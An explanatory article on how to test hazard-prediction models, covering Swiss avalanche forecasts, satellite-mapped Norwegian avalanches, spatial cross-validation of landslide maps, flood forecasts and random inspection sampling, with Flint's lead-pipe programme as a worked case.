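Real danger does not drop by a whole level at the elevation limit. One level equals three sub-levels, and each sub-level multiplied the event ratio for natural avalanches by about 2.2, so subtracting a level implies that these avalanches become about ten times less likely just below the limit. In the 2020–21 trial, the danger-level model still gave the full published level in 54.5% of its predictions for south-facing slopes that were below the limit but faced a named direction. The figure was 19.6% for south-facing slopes that were below the limit and also faced outside the named range. If the model is right, subtracting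 a whole level is often too much when a slope fails only the elevation condition.

Techel and colleagues acknowledge that better methods probably exist. A crude rule may have lowered the human forecasts' score, and sorting the models' predictions into the bulletin's classes may have lowered the models' score, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

The rule can also mislead a road agency because it describes where avalanches start, not how far they run. A road at 1,200 metres may lie below slopes at 2,200 metres. The February bulletin warned that isolated natural avalanches could be very large and that exposed stretches of transport routes might be in danger. An agency that looked up the road's elevation would get 3-minus, but the relevant level is the 4-minus on the slopes above. The agency should apply the rule to the release areas, then use a hazard map or a flow simulation to judge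 whether an avalanche could reach the road.

### When a warning changes the outcome

For human-triggered avalanches, the bulletin's event ratio rose with each class until the highest, level 4, where it fell. The likely reason is that people read the bulletin and stay away. Far fewer people enter avalanche terrain at level 4, so they trigger fewer avalanches, but the number of reference values stays the same.

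Suppose 1,000 people ski steep slopes on a day at level 3 and 1% of them trigger an avalanche, which gives 10 avalanches. At level 4, only 100 people go out and 5% trigger one, which gives 5. The number of avalanches has halved, although each skier is five times as likely to trigger one. A tester who counts only avalanches could conclude that level 4 is safer than level 3, when there were fewer avalanches because the warning kept people off the slopes.

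The models' event ratios did not decrease in the highest class, but this does not necessarily make the models better than the bulletin, because the public cannot see their output. When a model predicts high danger and the bulletin does not, people still go out and may trigger avalanches that count in the model's favour. The comparison for human-triggered avalanches may therefore be biased against the bulletin at high danger levels.

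Counting people as well as avalanches would help. GPS tracks from ski tourers show which slopes people crossed without triggering an avalanche, and the published data include points from such tracks. But skiers choose their slopes carefully, and if they avoid every unstable slope, even the number of avalanches per skier will understate the danger to someone who doesn't.

This problem mostly doesn't affect natural avalanches, because they release whether or not anyone is there. But the warning can still affect the records. At danger level 4, fewer skiers are out to report avalanches, while observers may be looking for them more carefully.

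Road closures change the outcome even more directly. Suppose an agency closes a road on 20 days and avalanches reach it on 8 of them. If the agency judges its closures by accidents, all 20 look unnecessary, because there were no cars to hit. If it counts avalanches that reached the road, only 12 were false alarms. It also needs to record separately any avalanche it triggered with explosives during a closure. That avalanche happened partly because the agency closed the road, so it is weak evidence that one would have reached the road that day anyway.

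### Daily use and the test that roads need

Swiss forecasters began using the danger-level model in their daily discussion in the winter of 2023–24, according to Sciena. According to Hartl's interview, published in February 2025, two forecasters each propose a danger level, the model produces a third, and the median becomes the starting point for discussion. If the three levels are 3-plus, 4-minus and 3-plus, the team starts at 3-plus. The model can affect the median only when the two forecasters differ. They can also leave out the model's level if they are confident it is wrong.

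People still made the forecast in the winter of 2025–26. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI model ‘listens’ to the mountain to detect avalanches*, Techel says he studies the data and makes his own forecast before using the models to test it. He says the models make mistakes, especially at the highest danger levels. If SLF keeps the forecasts that people make before consulting the models, researchers could score those forecasts separately from the final bulletin.

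From the winter of 2026–27, the bulletin gives separate information for each of 149 warning regions, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Planung von Skitouren* (2026). Techel told Hartl in 2025 that two or three forecasters could not assess every region separately, and that a machine would have to do much of the work. The added detail also makes the forecast harder to check. The 2,977 natural avalanches in the three-winter study average about 20 per region, or fewer than 7 per region each winter, which is too few to show whether the forecast works in a particular region.

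The closest Swiss equivalent to these studies for road closures is a comparison of the natural-avalanche model with radar. Permanent radars monitor certain avalanche paths, and some automatically close the road below when they detect an avalanche. They record avalanches almost as they happen, even at night and in storms. Techel told Hartl that the model reacted slightly late compared with the radars, probably because it was trained on observations by people, who often notice avalanches only after the weather clears.

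This delay matters for roads because a warning that arrives after the avalanche can't protect drivers. But the comparison tested the timing of a regional prediction, not decisions to close a road. A proper test would record the model's prediction for each avalanche path before every decision, what the agency decided, and whether an avalanche reached the road. It would also need to include days when the road stayed open and nothing happened. The agency could then count misses and unnecessary closures at different thresholds.

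### Avalanches mapped by satellite in Norway

Satellite radar can record avalanches without observers or good visibility, and it covers a much larger area than a roadside radar. In *Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations* (2026), Grahn, Bianchi and colleagues used satellite radar to map avalanche debris across Norway and parts of Sweden over five winters. They then trained a neural network to predict each day's avalanche activity from SNOWPACK simulations of the previous five days.

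The satellites usually passed every six days, so the exact date of an avalanche was unknown. The team therefore split each avalanche's weight equally among the days when it could have happened. The weight was the area of the debris raised to the power of 1.5, so an avalanche with 40,000 square metres of debris counted eight times as much as one with 10,000.

The team trained the network on four winters and tested it on 2019–20. Averaged over six days and the whole region, predicted and mapped activity had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Within single 20 km squares, the correlation was only 0.55. At the peak of the winter, the network predicted only 60% of the mapped activity. The correlation can be high despite this kind of error, since a model that always predicted 60% of the true value would have a correlation of 1.

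Even the regional result probably overstates the network's skill somewhat. The team used the test winter to choose the final version of the network, and left out any square that had no mapped avalanches all winter. An operational forecast would have to cover those squares too. Grahn and colleagues say that their results do not yet show operational forecasting skill.

The satellite record has its own gaps, because radar can miss small or dry avalanches. Some of the conditions that release avalanches may also make their debris easier to detect from space, so the network may partly have learned to predict whether debris is visible. The test winter, 2019–20, was not in the training data, but 642 of the 674 squares in the test had supplied training data from other winters.

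## Testing a learned map on places held back from training

The Norwegian network's test used mostly familiar squares, but a landslide susceptibility map has to rank slopes that weren't in its training data. Mapmakers train a model on recorded landslides, then apply it to every cell in the region, including valleys where nobody has recorded any. The most common way of testing such a map measures performance on a much easier task.

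### The random split

The modeller starts with an inventory of landslides and adds a similar number of points with no recorded slide. Each point has values for slope angle, rock type, rainfall and other predictors. The modeller trains the model on a random 70% of the points and tests it on the other 30%. In cross-validation, the modeller divides the points into groups called folds, often ten. The modeller then trains the model on nine folds and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until every fold has been used for testing.

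The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Suppose three landslide points score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other points score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each landslide point with each of the other points gives nine pairs. The landslide point scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

A random split inflates this score because neighbouring points are nearly identical. Two cells 30 metres apart usually have the same rock, slope and rainfall, and often lie in the same landslide. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can get the second right by memorising the first. Statisticians call the similarity of nearby places spatial autocorrelation, and modellers call the resulting unfair advantage leakage.

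*Multi-scale spatial validation and probability calibration of pixel-based landslide susceptibility modeling* (Quiroz, 2026) studies 25 landslides in 32 square kilometres of northern Peru. The training data contained 30,000 cells, half of them inside those landslides, so each landslide supplied 600 cells on average. A random 70:30 split would put about 420 of these in the training set and 180 in the test set. A program could then get almost every test cell right by copying the label of the nearest training cell, without using any geological data, but it would be useless in the next valley. Quiroz therefore tested the model only on separate blocks of land.

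### How large the gap is

In *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leakage in the Arequipa region of southern Peru, using 1,460 landslides, 24 predictors and seven kinds of model. For random cross-validation, they randomly assigned the points to ten folds. For spatial cross-validation, they grouped the points into ten clusters by location, so each model was tested in an area that had supplied no training points.

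Random cross-validation gave scores 6–18% higher. The table shows the AUC of two of the models with a tenth of the data and with all of it. The nearest-neighbour model classifies a point using the training points with the most similar predictors, and C5.0 is a decision-tree method.

| Model | Data used | Random | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| C5.0 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
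| Nearest neighbour | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

With ten times as much data, the nearest-neighbour model gains 0.07 in the random test but only 0.03 in the spatial one. Much of the gain in the random test probably comes from having more training points right beside the test points. An agency that relied on the random test could pay for a much larger inventory and get less than half the improvement it expected.

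Leakage also affects which settings modellers choose. In the random test, the nearest-neighbour model did best when it used 27 training points for each prediction, but in the spatial test it did best with 241. Using a few very similar points works well when some of them come from the same hillside as the place being predicted. *Benchmarking data handling strategies for landslide susceptibility modeling using random forest workflows* also favours choosing settings with a spatial test, partly because doing so reduces artefacts on the finished map.

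The exact values from Arequipa need some caution, because the formula Kumar and colleagues print for AUC is the formula for overall accuracy. This is probably a slip, since they describe the score correctly. Random forest, C5.0 and a third complex model, the support vector machine, performed slightly better than the other models in both tests, so random cross-validation exaggerated the models' performance more than it changed which ones to choose.

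The spatial score also depends on the size of the areas held back. When Kumar and colleagues used fewer and larger folds, the test areas lay farther from the training areas and the spatial scores fell, while the random scores hardly changed. Quiroz found an average AUC of 0.91 with blocks 600 metres wide, 0.90 with 750-metre blocks and 0.85 with 900-metre blocks. With blocks of 1,200 metres or more, some folds contained only landslide cells or only stable ones, so AUC could not be calculated for them.

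Quiroz chose 900-metre blocks as a compromise, but even these may leave some leakage. The largest landslide covers 82.6 hectares and a block covers only 81, so this landslide must extend into at least two blocks, one of which can be in the training set while another is in the test set.

### The objection that spatial tests are too harsh

Spatial tests can have the opposite problem to random tests and underestimate a map's accuracy. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, point out that a spatial test checks only places far from the training data, although much of a map may be close to it. If a map is right 90% of the time near training points and 70% elsewhere, and half the region is near them, its true accuracy is 80%, but a strict spatial test would estimate it at 70%.

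They demonstrated this with an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon. They treated the map as the truth, so they knew the correct value for every cell. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest on 28 predictors, and compared the error estimated by each kind of test with the model's true error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of training points.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were evenly spread or randomly placed, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Two spatial methods were too pessimistic for all three layouts. The harsher one removed every training point within 350 km of the test point, slightly more than the distance over which biomass values were related. A circle of that radius in the middle of the study area covers about a quarter of it, so the model lost a large share of its training data before each prediction.

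Wadoux and colleagues conclude that only a new random sample of sites can give an accuracy figure that is certain to be unbiased. They are right, but agencies often have to judge a map before anyone has collected such a sample. Their argument also doesn't justify testing a landslide map with a random split, because landslide inventories cluster around roads and towns, and Wadoux and colleagues found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. The same four researchers and a fifth returned to the problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

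Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment and added two layouts, one that left parts of the map uncovered and one in which the model had to predict for an entirely new region. They see the dispute as a matter of degree, since most maps lie somewhere between those with training points spread throughout, which suit random cross-validation, and those that require predicting somewhere new, which suit spatial cross-validation.

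### Making the test as hard as the map

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend making the test about as difficult as the predictions needed for the map. One method, nearest-neighbour distance matching, first measures the distance from every cell on the map to the closest training point. The software then tries different ways of dividing the training points into folds. For each division, it measures the distance from every held-out point to the closest point still in training, and it keeps the division whose distances best match the map's. It measures fit with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of distances would have to shift to match the other.

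Distance matching resembles random cross-validation when the training points are scattered across the whole map, and spatial cross-validation, with larger gaps between training and test points, when they are clustered. In the Amazon experiment, it gave reliable estimates in every layout except the new region, where all the cross-validation methods overestimated the map's accuracy.

Matching distances does not ensure that the test points have the same terrain as the map. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, deal with both by giving some test points more weight than others. Here is an invented example with 100 test points:

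| Distance to nearest training point | Test points | Wrong predictions | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 9 (10%) | 20% |
| Long | 10 | 3 (30%) | 80% |

The plain error rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%. But most of the map is far from any training point, so the error rate to expect across it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%, or 26%. In general, the estimate is:

estimated error = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

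Here L is the error at each test point and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Brenning and Suesse choose the weights so that the weighted test points match the map in the share of each distance class and each class of terrain or other predictor. Weighting can only adjust the influence of existing test cases, so they also create harder ones by removing the training points within varying distances of a test point.

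A drawback of weighting is that the result can depend mostly on a few points. In the example, it depends mostly on the ten distant points, because each counts 36 times as much as a near one. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²), which is about 16 here instead of 100.

Brenning and Suesse tested the weighting method on artificial landscapes with 200 training points each. It was nearly unbiased whether the points were random, clustered or concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient. Distance matching removed the bias for clustered points but not for points concentrated at one end of the gradient. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat weighting and matching as two versions of the same idea. These results suggest that weighting is the better choice when an inventory over-represents certain terrain.

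Correcting an uneven sample can also lower the estimated error. Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide in Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so ordinary tests gave too much weight to the places where it is hardest to predict. Weighting typically reduced the estimated error by 15–35%, though the effective sample size was only 63. Nobody has measured the map's true error across rural Germany, so the artificial landscapes are better evidence that the method works.

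If a landslide inventory is concentrated near roads, a modeller could use the same weights to make it represent remote slopes. But weights cannot restore landslides missing from the inventory, and giving remote slopes more weight gives more weight to the apparent false alarms there. Brenning and Suesse also warn that the method may be hard to apply to rare extreme events, because there are few test cases to weight.

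### Where the measured accuracy applies

Some cells have conditions that no training or test point represents, such as a rock type found only in one unvisited valley, so cross-validation cannot measure accuracy there. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposes calculating a map's area of applicability, the part where conditions resemble the training data closely enough for the measured accuracy to hold, and marking the cells outside it.

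The calculation uses distance between predictor values instead of distance on the ground. The modeller puts all predictors on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model, as the tutorial for the software package CAST explains. A difference in an important predictor then counts for more than a difference in a minor one. The dissimilarity index of a cell is:

DI = dₘᵢₙ ÷ d̄

Here dₘᵢₙ is the distance from the cell to the most similar training point, and d̄ is the average distance between pairs of training points. A cell with the same predictor values as a training point has an index of 0. An index of 1 means the cell is as far from its most similar training point as two training points are from each other on average.

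To set the threshold, the software calculates the same index for each training point, comparing it only with points in other folds. The usual threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the lower quartile is 0.10 and the upper quartile is 0.30, values above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20, or 0.60, are outliers. If the largest remaining value is 0.58, a cell with an index of 0.4 is inside the area of applicability and a cell with an index of 0.8 is outside.

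The threshold therefore depends on how the modeller made the folds. In a random split of clustered points, nearly every training point has a close match in another fold, so the threshold is low and the area of applicability is small. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, a random test gives a very high accuracy that applies only to a limited area, so it is a mistake to print that accuracy beside the whole map. When they compared estimated and true errors only inside the area of applicability, the two were closer.

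The prediction for a cell inside the area can still be wrong because the predictors leave something out. Two slopes may have the same rock, angle and rainfall, but a road crew may have cut away the foot of one of them last year. The relationships in the training data may also fail elsewhere. In Quiroz's model, nearly all the predictive power came from rock type and elevation, and almost none came from slope angle. With only 25 landslides in the data, elevation may partly identify particular hillsides. Another valley with the same rock at the same elevation would count as similar to the training data even if different slopes fail there.

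Two sets of models can also pass a spatial test and still place the danger in different locations. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (Mundayatt, Anil and colleagues, 2026) maps floods and landslides in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala using two training strategies. One let models use data from nearby land in a different environmental zone, and the other trained each model only on its own zone. On places held back from training, sharing data across zones raised the AUC for floods in Nepal from 0.728 to 0.886. But training within one zone gave lower average squared errors in the predicted probabilities for both hazards in Nepal.

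Mundayatt and colleagues then combined each set of predictions with the same kinds of data on exposure and vulnerability to produce maps with nine risk classes. Agreement between the two maps was 0.71 in Nepal and 0.52 in Kerala, on a scale where 1 means identical maps. An agency in Kerala could send inspectors to quite different places depending on which training strategy the modellers chose.

### What a balanced test set hides

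Most of these tests share another problem, which has nothing to do with location. Modellers often use equal numbers of landslide and stable points, because a model trained on very few landslides may learn to ignore them. On the ground, stable cells are far more common. Take a map that correctly flags 90% of landslide cells (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of stable cells (its specificity):

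| Out of 10,000 cells | Half slide | 1% slide |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide cells | 5,000 | 100 |
| Landslide cells flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Stable cells | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Stable cells flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |

The map has the same AUC in both columns, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from nine in ten in the balanced sample to one in twelve in the real landscape.

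The same correction applies to the scores. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a balanced sample, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that sample. The real odds are the sample odds multiplied by the ratio of landslide cells to stable cells in the landscape. If 1% of cells slide, this ratio is 1/99, so the odds fall to 1 to 11 and the probability to 8.3%. Landslides cover about 13% of Quiroz's study area, so a score of 0.9 there would correspond to a probability of about 57%. For this reason, Quiroz treats the scores as a ranking and warns against reading them as probabilities for the landscape.

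Quiroz took stable points only from land more than 300 metres from any mapped landslide, to avoid labelling unstable ground as safe. This is sensible, but it removes many of the hardest cases from the test, and a planner may well have to decide about a house 100 metres from a known slide.

An 8.3% success rate can still be useful to inspectors, who would find a landslide cell 1% of the time if they chose cells at random. The map makes their search about eight times as productive, but without a site study it would be a poor basis for refusing a building permit.

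These calculations help readers interpret accuracy figures in the news. India Today's *AI mapping flags landslide hotspots across Meghalaya* reports that a map of the north-east Indian state had an accuracy of "over 90 per cent". Researchers at North-Eastern Hill University made the map by combining ten machine-learning models. The map classes about 7% of the state as very high risk and another 6% as high risk.

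If half the test sample was landslides, an accuracy of 90% could correspond to the 8.3% in the table. If the sample reflected a landscape where 1% of cells slide, a map that marked the whole state as safe would be 99% accurate. Readers also cannot compare the 90% figure with the results from Arequipa unless the researchers say whether they held back single points or whole areas. The model's most influential predictor was nearness to roads. This may be because roads damage slopes, because landslides near roads are more likely to be reported, or both. Learning either pattern would raise the model's score on test points from the same inventory.

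The project's entry in a government research database, India Science and Technology's *Landslide susceptibility Mapping and Monitoring using Machine Learning and IoT*, describes plans to monitor active landslides with a network of connected sensors. These sensors may allow a better check of the map if the team also puts some on slopes marked as low risk, where they could detect landslides the map missed.

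Geolava sells a system that rates the condition of roads and drains from aerial, satellite and street-level images. Its chief executive, Hantz Févry, says in Tom's Guide's *Will your neighborhood flood during a hurricane?* that the system forecast flood risk on the Florida transport department's road assets "with about 87% accuracy". Suppose this means a sensitivity and a specificity of 87%, and 2% of road sections flood in a year. Out of 1,000 sections, the system would flag about 17 of the 20 that flood and 127 that don't, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. If 87% is instead the share of all sections it classified correctly, predicting no floods anywhere would score higher, at 98%.

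Févry says that Geolava reissues its forecasts whenever new observations arrive. That helps road crews, but a fair test has to specify in advance which forecast counts, for example the last one issued at least 48 hours before the storm. Otherwise, the company could take credit for a correction made when the water was rising. The department has signed a multi-year contract, and Févry says the company will compare its forecasts with what happens and measure the warning time they give and changes in emergency repairs and road closures. Those results would be much more informative than the 87%.

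### The storm of May 2023 in Emilia-Romagna

Researchers can also test a finished map against a later disaster, without splitting the data. In May 2023, extreme rain caused more than 65,000 landslides across 72 square kilometres in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. Qadri and Ceccato (2025), in *Landslide Susceptibility Map Based on Machine Learning*, used these landslides to test random-forest maps trained on data from the whole country and from a smaller area. They made separate maps for all types of landslide and for rapid ones triggered by rain.

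The local map for all landslide types did best, with 83.45% of the storm's landslides in its highest susceptibility classes. The local map for rapid landslides did worse, although rain had caused the disaster. Qadri and Ceccato attribute this to a shortage of training data. Restricting a model to the right kind of landslide may therefore make its map worse if few examples remain.

The 83.45% figure is more impressive the less land the highest classes cover. If they cover 30% of the land, landslides were 2.8 times as common there as expected by chance, but only 1.2 times as common if they cover 70%. The same check would suit Meghalaya, where the top two classes cover about 13% of the state. If 65% of the next monsoon's landslides fell inside those classes, landslides would be 5 times as common there as expected by chance.

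This comparison is fairest when it covers only the land that received the heaviest rain in May 2023. A dangerous slope that received little rain had little chance to fail, so it should not count as a false alarm.

Testing on a later event only partly solves the problem of leakage. The new landslides cannot be in an inventory completed before the storm, but many may have happened on or beside old landslides that are in it. The test is still realistic for a planner who works near known landslides. If the map will be used in a valley with no records, a tester should also score just the new landslides that lie more than, say, a kilometre from any in the training data. Because all 65,000 landslides came from one storm, they cannot show how well the map would perform after an earthquake or a wet winter.

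### River gauges held back from training

Flood forecasters can separate test places from training places more clearly, because a river gauge records dated measurements at a known point. They train a model on some gauges, then compare its forecasts for the others with the measurements recorded there. Since the model was not trained on those measurements, the comparison tests how well it forecasts rivers without gauges.

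In the largest test of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2024, Nearing and colleagues evaluated Google's river flood forecasts, which come from a different system than its newer urban flash flood forecasts. They used records from 5,680 gauges and scored the model at gauges whose data had not been used to train it. The model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead had reliability similar to or better than that of same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system. Google was already issuing public forecasts for more than 80 countries when the paper was published.

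Leakage can occur here too, because a gauge 5 km downstream of another measures nearly the same water, so holding back one and training on the other tests very little. Holding back whole river basins, or whole continents, is a stricter test. Rivers with gauges also differ from rivers without them, since governments tend to put gauges on large rivers and near towns. A small, steep catchment in a country with few gauges may be unlike anything in the training or test set, and a good average over thousands of held-back gauges would not show how well the forecast works there.

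## What random spot checks can prove

Even the gauges and landslides held back for testing are in places that somebody had a reason to observe. To estimate how often a map is wrong across a whole region, an agency can choose places at random and send inspectors to them. This works for hazards an inspector can see on the day, such as a blocked culvert, but much less well for hazards that show only in rare events. Some of the best evidence on such checks comes from lead water pipes, because models predict where the pipes are and digging shows whether the prediction was right.

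### Chosen sites and random sites

In 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, switched to river water without treating it properly, and the water corroded its lead service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the mains. Nobody knew which homes had them. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues built a machine-learning model to help the city find out, and describe it in *ActiveRemediation* (2018).

The first 171 digs of the main replacement programme found lead at 165 homes, or 96%. But officials had chosen these homes for their high lead readings or because young children, pregnant women, veterans or elderly people lived there, and most were in three neighbourhoods. Crews eventually excavated almost 32,000 properties and replaced about 11,600 lines, or 36%, according to EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), a release from Michigan's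 environment department. The early rate would have been far too high an estimate for the whole city.

A probability sample gives every place a known chance of selection. If each road segment has a 1 in 300 chance, each one checked stands for 300. Nobody knows how many others a hand-picked site stands for, and checking more hand-picked sites only gives a more precise answer about the kind of site people pick. Weights like Brenning and Suesse's cannot correct for kinds of site that nobody checked.

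Checking sites chosen on suspicion is still useful. One lead pipe on a street marked lead-free disproves the label, and an agency that only wants to remove hazards should look where it expects them. But it should keep those results out of its estimate for the whole map.

Random checks also have to be affordable. A full excavation in Flint cost $2,500 even when it found only copper. Abernethy's team persuaded the city to use a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it away. It could expose a pipe for as little as $250. The team used some of these inspections to check a statistically representative sample of homes. However, a hydrovac cannot dig through pavement, and 20–25% of attempts failed. If homes with paved-over pipes differ from the rest, the sample no longer represents the city.

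### Estimating the error of a whole map

An agency can usually learn more by dividing the map into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. In this invented example, a map covers 100,000 road segments, and inspectors check 100 in each of three strata. Wrong labels in the high-risk stratum are false alarms, and wrong labels in the other two are misses.

| Map label | Segments | Checked | Wrong labels |
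|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Low risk, near the threshold | 15,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Low risk, far from the threshold | 80,000 | 100 | 1 |

Simply adding up the errors gives 46 out of 300, or 15%. This is much too high, because a third of the checks went to high-risk segments, which make up only 5% of the map. The stratified estimate weights each stratum by its share of the map:

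p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

Here W is a stratum's share of all segments and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the error rates found in each. The result is 0.05 × 40% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.80 × 1%, or about 3.6%. The variance is the sum, over the strata, of:

W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of segments checked in the stratum, N is the total number of segments in the stratum, and p is its error rate. The term 1 − n/N reduces the uncertainty as the share of segments checked grows. The standard error, which is the square root of the total variance, is 0.9 percentage points, so the map's error rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. That range is rough because the checks found only one error in one of the strata.

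That stratum also accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, because it covers most of the map. The one error found there represents an estimated 800 missed hazardous segments, slightly more than the 750 in the stratum near the threshold. An agency should also look at the strata separately, because the overall error rate of 3.6% combines about 2,000 false alarms with about 1,550 misses, and the misses may matter far more.

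### When the checks find nothing

Suppose instead that the agency draws 300 segments at random from all 95,000 marked as low risk, and the inspectors find no hazard. If a share p of the segments is hazardous, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of checks.

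So up to about 950 hazardous segments may remain, though this does not mean that 950 is likely. If more remained, 300 checks would have found at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

A stronger claim takes far more work. To rule out M or more hazardous segments among N, the agency needs about N × (1 − 0.05^(1/M)) random checks that all find nothing:

| Claim about the 95,000 segments | Checks needed, all without a hazard |
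|---|---|
| Fewer than 950 are hazardous | 300 |
| Fewer than 100 are hazardous | 2,800 |
| Fewer than 10 are hazardous | 24,600 |
| None is hazardous | 90,250 |

The agency would have to check about a quarter of all the segments to show that fewer than ten remain, and 95% of them to show that none remains. Inspecting the last 5% as well would take little extra work.

If the 300 checks find one hazard, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 1,500 segments. Repairing that segment does not bring the limit back down to 950, because finding the hazard is still evidence about the segments nobody checked.

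The limit also applies only to the whole map. All 950 hazardous segments could be in one mountain district that received no checks. An agency that needs a limit for each district has to sample each one separately, so 300 clean checks in each of 20 districts would mean 6,000 checks.

### Hazards that inspectors overlook

These limits assume that an inspector who visits a hazardous segment always notices the hazard. If inspectors notice only a share s of hazards, the upper limit must be divided by s.

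| Share of hazards noticed | Segments that may remain after 300 clean checks | Checks needed to show fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 24,600 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 30,700 |
| 50% | 1,900 | 49,200 |

If inspectors notice only one hazard in five, visiting all 95,000 segments once would not show that fewer than ten hazards remain, because if there were ten, the inspectors would still have an 11% chance of missing them all.

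In Flint, crews exposed parts of some service lines and recorded the whole line as copper when only a small section was, Michigan Public (2019) reports. Mixed lines are common there. In the inspection results that Abernethy and colleagues tabulate, 2,203 of 6,777 homes (33%) had lead on the public side and copper on the private side, so checking only the pipe in the basement would have missed the lead at every one of those 2,203 homes.

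Clean results cannot reveal this problem, since an inspector who misses every hazard also reports none. The agency has to measure s separately. It can send inspectors to sites with known hazards without telling them the hazards are there, or have a second team repeat some visits. If the second team finds 50 hazards and the first team found 40 of them, the first team's s is about 80%. That estimate is too high if both teams tend to miss the same things, such as a hollow under an intact road surface.

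Segments that inspectors cannot reach cause a similar problem. If a quarter of the selected segments are behind locked gates, the 1% limit applies only to the accessible three-quarters of the network. Drawing replacement segments restores the number of checks but adds no information about the segments behind the gates.

### Getting more from each check

With a fixed number of checks, an agency gets the most precise overall estimate by sampling each stratum in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the stratum's size and p is its error rate. The agency has to guess the error rates in advance, usually from a small pilot. In the three-stratum example, it would make about 54 checks in the high-risk stratum, 72 near the threshold and 174 far below it. This reduces the standard error from 0.9 to 0.8 percentage points. A segment near the threshold is then about twice as likely to be checked as one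 far below it.

Another reason to sample heavily near the threshold is that new evidence is most likely to change a decision there. Suppose inspection is worthwhile where more than 5% of segments are hazardous. If 100 checks in the stratum near the threshold find five hazards, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Another 400 checks at the same hazard rate would narrow this range to roughly 3–7%. However, concentrating checks there weakens the guarantee elsewhere. If only 100 checks go to the 80,000 segments far from the threshold, up to about 2,400 of those segments could be hazardous even if the checks find no hazards.

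A simple random draw can also leave large gaps on the map and put several checks on the same hillside. Spatially balanced sampling spreads the checks out. In one version, the local pivotal method, software takes two neighbouring segments that each have, say, a 1% chance of selection. It picks one at random, raises its chance to 2% and lowers the other's to zero. Repeating this until every chance is either zero or 100% produces a well-spread sample, and each segment still has a 1% chance of selection overall.

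Spreading out the checks makes the sample more informative only if neighbouring places tend to have similar errors. A regular grid with a random start is simpler, but it can mislead if the hazard repeats at the same spacing as the grid, for example at evenly spaced culverts. The ordinary variance formula usually overstates the uncertainty of a well-spread sample, so statisticians use formulas that compare neighbouring checks.

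Model-assisted estimation goes further by using the model's prediction at every place, checked or not. Let f be the predicted probability of a hazard, and let y be 1 where an inspector finds one and 0 otherwise. If every place has the same chance of selection, the estimate is:

average of f over all places + average of (y − f) over the checked places

Suppose a model covers 10,000 homes and its average predicted chance of lead is 30%. The city checks 400 homes at random. Their average prediction is 31%, but only 26% have lead, so the model's predictions are about 5 points too high on average. Subtracting 5 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate for the city of 25%, or 2,500 homes. This estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased, because the city uses the random checks to estimate the model's bias and subtract it.

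How much the model helps depends on how well it predicts individual homes. The variance of y is about 0.19 here. If the variance of y − f is 0.08, the 400 checks give about as precise an estimate as 960 would without the model. If the model predicts poorly, the variance of y − f can exceed that of y, and in that case the city would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction to averages and other quantities, such as the relation between a home's age and its risk of lead. Some versions multiply f by a weight chosen from the data, so a poor model gets a weight near zero and does little harm to the estimate.

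Both methods need checks drawn at random from the places the estimate covers. They also need predictions from a model that did not train on those checks, because otherwise y − f will look too small. Cross-validation can supply such predictions. Neither method lowers the 1% limit if y is 0 at all 300 checked segments, because the checks then contain no hazardous segment on which to test the predictions.

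### Flint's hit rates

The hit rate in Flint is the share of excavations that found a line to replace, either lead or galvanised steel. BlueConduit, which sells pipe-prediction models, gives figures for the years with and without the model:

| Period | How the city chose homes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | With the model | 70% (6,228 of 8,833) |
| 2018 | Without the model | 15% (1,567 of 10,531) |
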